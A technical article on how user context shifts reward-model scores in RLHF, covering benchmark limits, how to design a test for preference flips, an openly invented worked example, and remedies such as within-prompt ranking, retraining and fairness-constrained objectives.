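An answer-specific shift could affect accuracy if the prompt contained user context. About 70% of the prompts come from real conversations with chatbots, and some of them probably include details about the user. But the benchmark never repeats a prompt with a different user, so you can't separate any effect of the user from everything else that makes a prompt easy or hard.

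Malik and colleagues also found that the benchmark predicts well how reward models perform in best-of-N sampling. They used each of 113 reward models to pick the best of 16 answers to each prompt, and the quality of the chosen answers had a correlation of 0.87 with the benchmark score.

The relationship between a reward model's benchmark score and the policy's performance is much weaker for RLHF. The same policy was trained with PPO using 17 different reward models. It started with an average of 54.1 on nine tasks, and a comparable model trained without a separate reward model had reached 60.3. Reward models with benchmark scores anywhere from 49.8 to 68.5 brought the policy to about that level. Results dropped significantly when the reward model was built on a different starting model from the policy or trained on different kinds of prompts. Even a reward model based on Llama 3.1 Instruct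 was a poor match for a policy from the Tulu series, although both descend from the same Llama base model.

Malik and colleagues conclude that accuracy is necessary but not sufficient for RLHF. They advise developers to "take the recipe" of a high-scoring reward model instead of its finished weights, and train a new one with similar data and settings from a model related to the policy. This is good advice for performance, but no one has tested the new reward model with user context. Bradley-Terry training does not fix the offset that a model adds to every score for a given prompt, so the new model's scores could rise where the original's fell. The developer should therefore test the retrained model, even if someone has already tested the original.

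Ranking accuracy also counts every wrong ranking equally, even though some errors barely affect training. Shang and colleagues developed versions of this metric that give more weight to errors likely to mislead the policy. These usually predict the results of RLHF better than ordinary accuracy, but the correlation can still be weak. A reward model's usefulness also depends on the policy it trains and the training algorithm, and leaderboard scores don't account for either.

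### When several models are equally accurate

On the RewardBench 2 leaderboard, the first Skywork 8B model averages 73.1 and an 8B model from the Allen Institute for AI averages 72.8. Both are built on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. Skywork's model scores higher on safety (93.3 against 89.6), and the Allen Institute's scores higher on factual accuracy (74.3 against 69.9). The averages give a developer no good reason to prefer either model, and the PPO results suggest that much larger gaps may not matter.

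Machine learning researchers call this situation multiplicity. *Perceptions of the Fairness Impacts of Multiplicity in Machine Learning* (2024) defines it as several models being equally well suited to a task but giving different predictions for individuals. A bank might have two equally accurate models, one of which approves a loan that the other denies. The bank would then find it hard to justify a denial to the applicant.

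The disagreements may mostly affect certain groups. *The Cost of Arbitrariness for Individuals* (2024) looked at classifiers that label online comments as toxic. About 30% of comments that mention Christianity could get a different label depending on which model the developer chose, compared with about 68% of comments that mention Muslims. Overall accuracy would not have revealed this difference.

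When accuracy doesn't settle which reward model to use, the developer's choice determines how the people whom the candidates treat differently will be treated. A developer who picks the top model because it leads by 0.3 points makes this decision without noticing. *Arbitrariness Lies Beyond the Fairness-Accuracy Frontier* (2023) calls such a choice arbitrary if the developer has no justification for it.

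Multiplicity also means that a developer may be able to treat users better without giving up accuracy. *Be Intentional About Fairness!* (2025) cites an argument that the legal doctrine of disparate impact, which covers practices that disadvantage a protected group even unintentionally, could require companies to look for less discriminatory models of equal accuracy. The argument fits lending or hiring better than reward models, which don't make decisions about people directly. But when several reward models are good enough, it still makes sense to compare how they treat users.

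Choosing a popular reward model carries another risk. If many developers train with the same one, the way its scores change with user context could carry over to many chatbots. *Perceptions of the Fairness Impacts of Multiplicity in Machine Learning* gives a similar example from hiring, in which every company uses the same system and an applicant it rejects can't get a job anywhere.

Existing test results aren't enough to compare the candidate reward models. *Selecting for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (2025) points out that developers have limited labeled data and can't observe every point on which their models disagree. Developers need to compare the candidates on prompts like those their own users will write.

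### Designing a test

Before scoring anything, the developer should decide which differences between users should change the answer, because a reward model that reverses its preference when the user changes may be biased or may be adjusting correctly.

The user contexts in the test should take the same form as in the product, such as stored memories, a profile in the system prompt or a remark earlier in the conversation. Each kind of user needs several versions, perhaps five, so that the result doesn't depend on one piece of text. The test also needs a neutral context with the same headings and about the same length, describing someone average in every respect.

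**The test answers should come from the policy.** Four per prompt are enough at first, sampled with the same settings as in training. Answers from a stronger model are easier to get but less useful, since a wrong score matters most for an answer the policy is likely to give. If the policy will read the user context, some answers should come from prompts that include it. A test with only generic answers would miss an own-prompt bonus like the one Demir and colleagues found.

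Each reward model should score the answers in its own chat template, and the developer should check that no input exceeds the model's limit. It is also worth scoring some answers twice, with different batch sizes, to see how many preferences change when the user information stays the same. Batch size alone changed some decisions in Ghazaryan and Dönmez's pronoun test.

To separate the two parts of the shift, the developer subtracts each prompt's average shift from the shift of each answer to that prompt. This leaves the answer-specific part. The average is also worth recording, in case someone later filters data with the same reward model.

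**Count the pairs that flip.** The number of pairs needed for a margin of error *m* around a flip rate *p* is roughly

$$n = \frac{1.96^2\,p(1-p)}{m^2}$$

For a flip rate of 10% and a margin of 3 percentage points, this gives 385 independent pairs. The six pairs formed from four answers to the same prompt are not independent, because they often flip together. The simplest solution is to use 385 prompts and draw one pair at random from each. Using all six pairs from each prompt is more efficient, but the margin of error must then be calculated by resampling whole prompts.

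**People should judge which answer suits the user.** They should know the subject, so a counselor could assess answers to users in distress and a financial adviser could assess answers about debt. They should see the user context and both answers, but not the scores. They should also judge pairs whose ranking didn't flip when the user context changed, because a reward model that ignores the user completely has no flips but may be wrong about every user who needs a different answer.

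One annotator per pair of answers is probably too few. In *CharacterFlywheel*, a report on chatbots that play characters in Meta's apps, Nie, Guan and colleagues (2026) had three annotators compare each pair. A reward model's accuracy was 59.0% both before and after training when measured on labels from one randomly chosen annotator, but it rose from 66.8% to 70.9% on pairs where all three agreed. The single labels were too noisy to show the improvement.

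**The developer can compare the remaining candidates in short training runs.** They train a copy of the policy with each one, using the same prompts, settings and number of steps, then compare the answers for each kind of user. The answers need a judge other than the reward model used in training, since a policy always scores well on that model. A control run without user context in the prompts helps show whether a gap between users comes from that context or from training in general.

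Such a comparison is practical for a small policy. Demir and colleagues trained a 4-billion-parameter policy in about 30 hours per run on three large GPUs, and measured bias every 100 steps. After correction for chance, their three language-model judges agreed only moderately (weighted kappa of 0.26 to 0.39, where 1 is perfect agreement). Automated judges can therefore detect a trend across thousands of answers, but people should check a sample.

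A useful record of the decision states which models the developer tested, the version and template used for each, the flip rates, which differences between users were supposed to matter, and why the developer chose the model they did. Anyone who later changes the policy, the prompt format or the memory feature can see which parts of the test to repeat.

### A worked example with invented scores

In this invented example, two reward models, P and Q, have the same leaderboard accuracy. A user asks whether to tell their manager about a mistake, and the policy writes three answers. The direct answer tells them to do it today. The gentle answer gives the same advice, acknowledges that this is frightening and suggests how to begin. The reassuring answer says that everyone makes mistakes and not to worry.

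| | P: no card | P: neutral | P: distressed | Q: no card | Q: neutral | Q: distressed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | 5.0 | 2.0 | 1.8 | 5.0 | 5.1 | 3.0 |
| Gentle | 4.0 | 1.0 | 1.2 | 4.0 | 4.0 | 3.5 |
| Reassuring | 0.0 | −3.0 | −3.0 | 0.0 | −0.1 | 4.0 |
| Average | 3.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 3.0 | 3.0 | 3.5 |

The distressed card and the neutral card both lower P's scores by three points, so the drop has nothing to do with distress, even though it makes P look much worse on average scores. The answer-specific shifts are only −0.2, +0.2 and 0, and the answers stay in the same order.

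Q's average rises by only half a point, but its answer-specific shifts are −2.5 for the direct answer, −1.0 for the gentle one and +3.5 for empty reassurance, which reverses the order of all three pairs. Ranking the gentle answer above the direct one may be an improvement. But Q now ranks empty reassurance above both, and that answer leaves the user with the same problem and less time to deal with it.

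The developer repeats this for 400 prompts, drawing one random pair of answers for each, and asks three counselors which answer in each pair is better for the distressed user. The table uses the majority's choice.

| | P | Q |
|---|---|---|
| Average shift with the distressed card | −3.0 | +0.4 |
| Pairs that flip with the neutral card | 36 (9%) | 32 (8%) |
| Pairs that flip with the distressed card | 44 (11%) | 88 (22%) |
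| Flips toward the counselors' choice | 26 | 30 |
| Flips away from it | 18 | 58 |
| Agreement with the counselors, no card | 69% | 70% |
| Agreement with the counselors, distressed card | 71% | 63% |

The distressed card lowers Q's accuracy in judging answers for distressed users by 7 percentage points, with a margin of error of about 4.5. P's accuracy rises by 2 points with a margin of about 3, so the true change could be zero. P flips about as many pairs with the distressed card as with the neutral one, which suggests that the user's distress has little effect on its choices.

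P is therefore the better choice for GRPO, though not for filtering data with a fixed cutoff. A test that compares only average scores, like the one Harry and colleagues used, would have favored Q.

Judging the pairs is the expensive part. Three judgments on each of 400 pairs make 1,200 judgments, which take 40 hours at two minutes each, and each additional kind of user adds another 40 hours. A developer with a smaller budget could start with the kinds of user whom bad advice would harm most.

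### Using scores only to rank answers

If the test finds mainly a prompt offset, the easiest remedy is to compare scores only within a prompt. Meta's experience shows how the problem can arise in a real product. Nie and colleagues trained 15 versions of a policy for AI characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger to make conversations more engaging. They trained their main reward model on annotators' choices between answers. They also trained classifiers on users' behavior to predict, for example, whether someone would give an answer a thumbs-up or continue the conversation within ten minutes.

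The classifiers gave too much weight to the mood of earlier messages and too little to the latest answer. They could also predict a reaction from the type of conversation without judging the answer, because the ratio of positive to negative reactions differed between types such as romantic role-play and requests for images. The resulting offset in their scores has an obvious cause, unlike the free offset in Bradley-Terry training. The classifiers learned from individual reactions, and a user who is already happy may be more likely to click thumbs-up whatever the answer.

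Nie and colleagues decided not to use the classifiers as a direct reward in reinforcement learning, partly because version 12 had failed. A reward model gave that version's answers a win rate of 70.7%, but real users' engagement fell. They kept two of the classifiers only to help rank candidate answers when selecting training examples. All the candidates follow the same earlier messages, so an offset caused by the mood of those messages cancels out in the ranking.

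Ranking answers can't remove biases that favor some answers over others. Users often gave a thumbs-up at the end of a conversation, where flattery is common, and rarely gave one to a clarifying question. A classifier trained on these reactions will still rank a flattering answer above a useful clarifying question.

Offsets also affected which prompts the team chose for training. To find difficult prompts, the team first selected those with the lowest average scores. This overrepresented role-play and romantic prompts by a factor of four, because long conversations scored lower in general. The team then switched to prompts whose answers had widely varying scores, because an offset can't change how much the scores vary.

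### Hiding the user context

A developer can also remove the profile before scoring. This takes one line of code and eliminates both parts of the shift to the extent that the profile causes them, but it is a good remedy only where everyone should get the same answer.

The policy may still respond to features removed from the reward model's input. Nie and colleagues removed all emojis from the text before scoring it, to stop the policy from using too many, but the average number per answer still rose from 0.2 to 0.48 over 120 training steps. They attribute this to the policy imitating the style of the conversation history, and their solution was to clean the training prompts as well. Emojis are much simpler than a user's distress, but a policy could similarly pick up an anxious or flattering tone from a conversation while the reward model scores a cleaned version.

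### Retraining the reward model

Kumar and colleagues tried to stop their reward models from reacting to statements such as "I am a woman." They made three new versions of each training example, with randomly chosen statements in front of the two answers, and kept the original preference label. The statements then no longer predict which answer is better, so a reward model that relies on them makes mistakes in training.

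The models trained on this data lost much less accuracy when the statements changed, and were about as accurate as before on ordinary answers. Training with statements about race also helped with statements about gender, and vice versa, though less than training with the same kind of statement. The models still clearly favored answers with no statement over answers with one.

The method would work somewhat differently for profile cards. Kumar and colleagues could put different statements in front of the two answers, so the loss penalized any preference between statements. A profile card is the same for both answers, so retraining would shrink only the answer-specific shift. If the developer uses a fixed cutoff, they could add Eisenstein and colleagues' centering penalty.

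Keeping the old labels also assumes that the added text never changes which answer is better. This is reasonable when the text only gives the gender of a user asking for legal advice, but often wrong when it describes a user in crisis. When the better answer should depend on the user, the developer needs new labels from people who have read the added text.

Choi, Subramaniam and colleagues (2026), in *Fairness Aware Reward Optimization*, change the training objective instead of the data. They add a limit on how much the reward model's predictions may differ between groups. The simplest version, demographic parity, requires

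$$\big|\,\mathbb{E}[\,p(y_{\text{chosen}} \succ y_{\text{rejected}} \mid x) \mid S=i\,] - \mathbb{E}[\,p(y_{\text{chosen}} \succ y_{\text{rejected}} \mid x) \mid S=j\,]\,\big| \le \gamma$$

where *S* is the group, *p* is the Bradley-Terry probability and γ is the largest difference allowed. In words, the reward model should be about equally confident in the preferred answers of every group. Equalized odds applies the same limit separately to pairs that the model ranks correctly and incorrectly. A version they call counterfactual fairness applies it among people who share a characteristic that may legitimately matter, such as age. Despite the name, it doesn't involve changing the group in a prompt and scoring the same answers again.

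Choi and colleagues trained reward models on PRISM and tested them on BBQ, a set of questions designed to reveal stereotypes. For the ambiguous questions, the right answer is that the text doesn't contain enough information to tell.

| Base model | Bias score before | Best bias score after | Accuracy before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 14.7 | 6.8 (demographic parity) | 63.9%, 63.2% |
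| Phi-3-Mini | 11.9 | 9.0 (counterfactual fairness) | 42.1%, 45.9% |
| Qwen-2.5-1.5B | 11.4 | 8.0 (counterfactual fairness) | 59.0%, 58.9% |

Bias fell in all three cases with little or no loss of accuracy. But the "before" figures come from the original language models, not from ordinary reward models trained on the same data, so it is unclear how much of the improvement came from the constraints. Choi and colleagues present a proof that a fairer reward leads to a policy at least as fair, up to a small error. In their experiments, they used the reward models to choose among fixed options or reorder finished answers, and did not train a policy by reinforcement learning.

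The method needs a group label for every training example, and its guarantee is weakest when the smallest group is small. Labels for psychological states would be hard to get and unreliable. The constraint uses score differences, so it doesn't restrict the prompt offset. It also applies to averages, so a reward model could flip many pairs when a card is added as long as its average confidence stayed equal. Adding a constraint may not make it easier to choose a model, either. *Arbitrariness Lies Beyond the Fairness-Accuracy Frontier* gives an example where adding one produces two models with the same accuracy and fairness but different decisions.

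### Training the policy on pairs of users

Demir and colleagues did not change their reward model but changed how the policy learned from it, using the same prompt pairs as their ordinary GRPO run. Their four modified objectives reduced bias to different degrees.

Response Matching penalizes the policy if it predicts different next words for the two prompts. It did well on multiple-choice tests but much worse on open questions, because a small change early in an answer can change the rest of it. One policy trained this way answered a question about the role of a male change management executive by explaining why gender doesn't matter. When the executive was female, it made her responsible for gender inclusion and described women as more empathetic.

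Reward Symmetrization scores every answer under both prompts and uses the average:

$$r_{\text{pair}} = \tfrac{1}{2}\big[\,r(x,y) + r(x',\tau(y))\,\big]$$

Here *x′* is the prompt about the other group, and τ swaps words such as "she" and "he" in the answer. Averaging the two scores reduces the advantage of an answer that scores well only under its own prompt, but it doesn't directly penalize the gap between them. An answer that scores 10 and 2 averages 6, so it still beats one that scores 5 under both prompts. The policies trained this way used fewer stereotypes but added whole paragraphs of unrequested comments on race or gender.

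Reward Expectation Matching penalizes the gap between the average scores for the two prompts. The reward model's prompt offset, which raises scores for white and male prompts by a constant amount, creates such a gap, so the method would penalize a difference that isn't in the answers.

The last method, Transformed Reward Expectation Matching, avoids this by scoring both sets of answers under the same prompt, after swapping the words that refer to race or gender. Any offset then applies to both sets equally. This method got the highest ratings from the language-model judges, and its remaining faults were mostly unnecessary comments or disclaimers.

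It also has limits. When the training data included prompts where race or gender should affect the answer, the policy gave fewer correct answers than after ordinary GRPO on questions that require treating groups differently, and its yes-or-no decisions were just as biased.

The word-swapping rule is the main obstacle to using the method for psychological profiles. Replacing "she" with "he" is easy, but no list of substitutions turns an answer for a panicking user into the equivalent answer for a calm one. Demir and colleagues note that a language model could do the rewriting, but it would cost much more and might introduce other changes. Scoring the unchanged answer under both cards is simpler, but then an answer's average score is the same whichever user it was for, so the policy would get no extra reward for adapting to either user.

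### Combining reward models

Averaging several reward models can hide their disagreement about a user. Suppose a distressed card increases the gentle answer's lead over the direct one by one point in one model and reduces it by one point in another. The average lead doesn't change, so the card appears to have no effect. If counselors consider the gentle answer better for this person, the first model was right and averaging has canceled out its correct adjustment. If the card shouldn't matter, averaging has helped, but only because the two errors happened to be the same size. The average can't distinguish between these cases. Averaging raw scores would make things worse, because the model with the larger scale would dominate.

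Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues (2025), in *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment*, propose keeping the disagreement. They train a small set of reward models, each with a weight, so that the weighted share preferring an answer matches the share of people who prefer it:

$$\sum_{j} \alpha_j\,\mathbf{1}\big[r_j(x,y_1) > r_j(x,y_2)\big] \;\approx\; \text{share of annotators who prefer } y_1$$

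In a weighted set of reward models, if 70% of annotators prefer the gentler of two answers, models with 70% of the total weight should prefer it too. Only the order of each model's scores matters, so offsets and scales have no effect. In experiments, these sets matched the annotators' divided opinions better than the best possible single reward model could.

Each reward model then trains its own policy. A product can show users several answers, let them choose a policy, or pick one at random in proportion to the weights. This preserves real differences of opinion, but it requires several training runs and data on how divided annotators are on each pair. The method doesn't turn existing models such as ArmoRM and Skywork into a calibrated set, because nobody trained them to match how people disagree. It also doesn't identify the right answer for a particular user. If 30% of annotators prefer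 an answer that would harm someone in a crisis, a calibrated set gives that answer 30% of the weight.

### Which remedy fits which result?

| Test result | Remedy to try first | What to watch for |
|---|---|---|
| Mostly an offset | Rank answers within each prompt | Cutoffs and prompt selection that still use raw scores |
| Many flips where users should get the same answer | Hide the context, or retrain with random contexts and unchanged labels | Signs of the user's state elsewhere in the conversation |
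| Many flips away from the judges' choice where users differ | Another reward model, or retraining with labels for each kind of user | Too few judgments for small groups |
| Few flips where the judges' choice depends on the user | Retraining with labels for each kind of user | Stereotyped answers that follow from the label |
| Acceptable scores, but a gap between users after training | Training on pairs of users | Less adaptation where it is needed |
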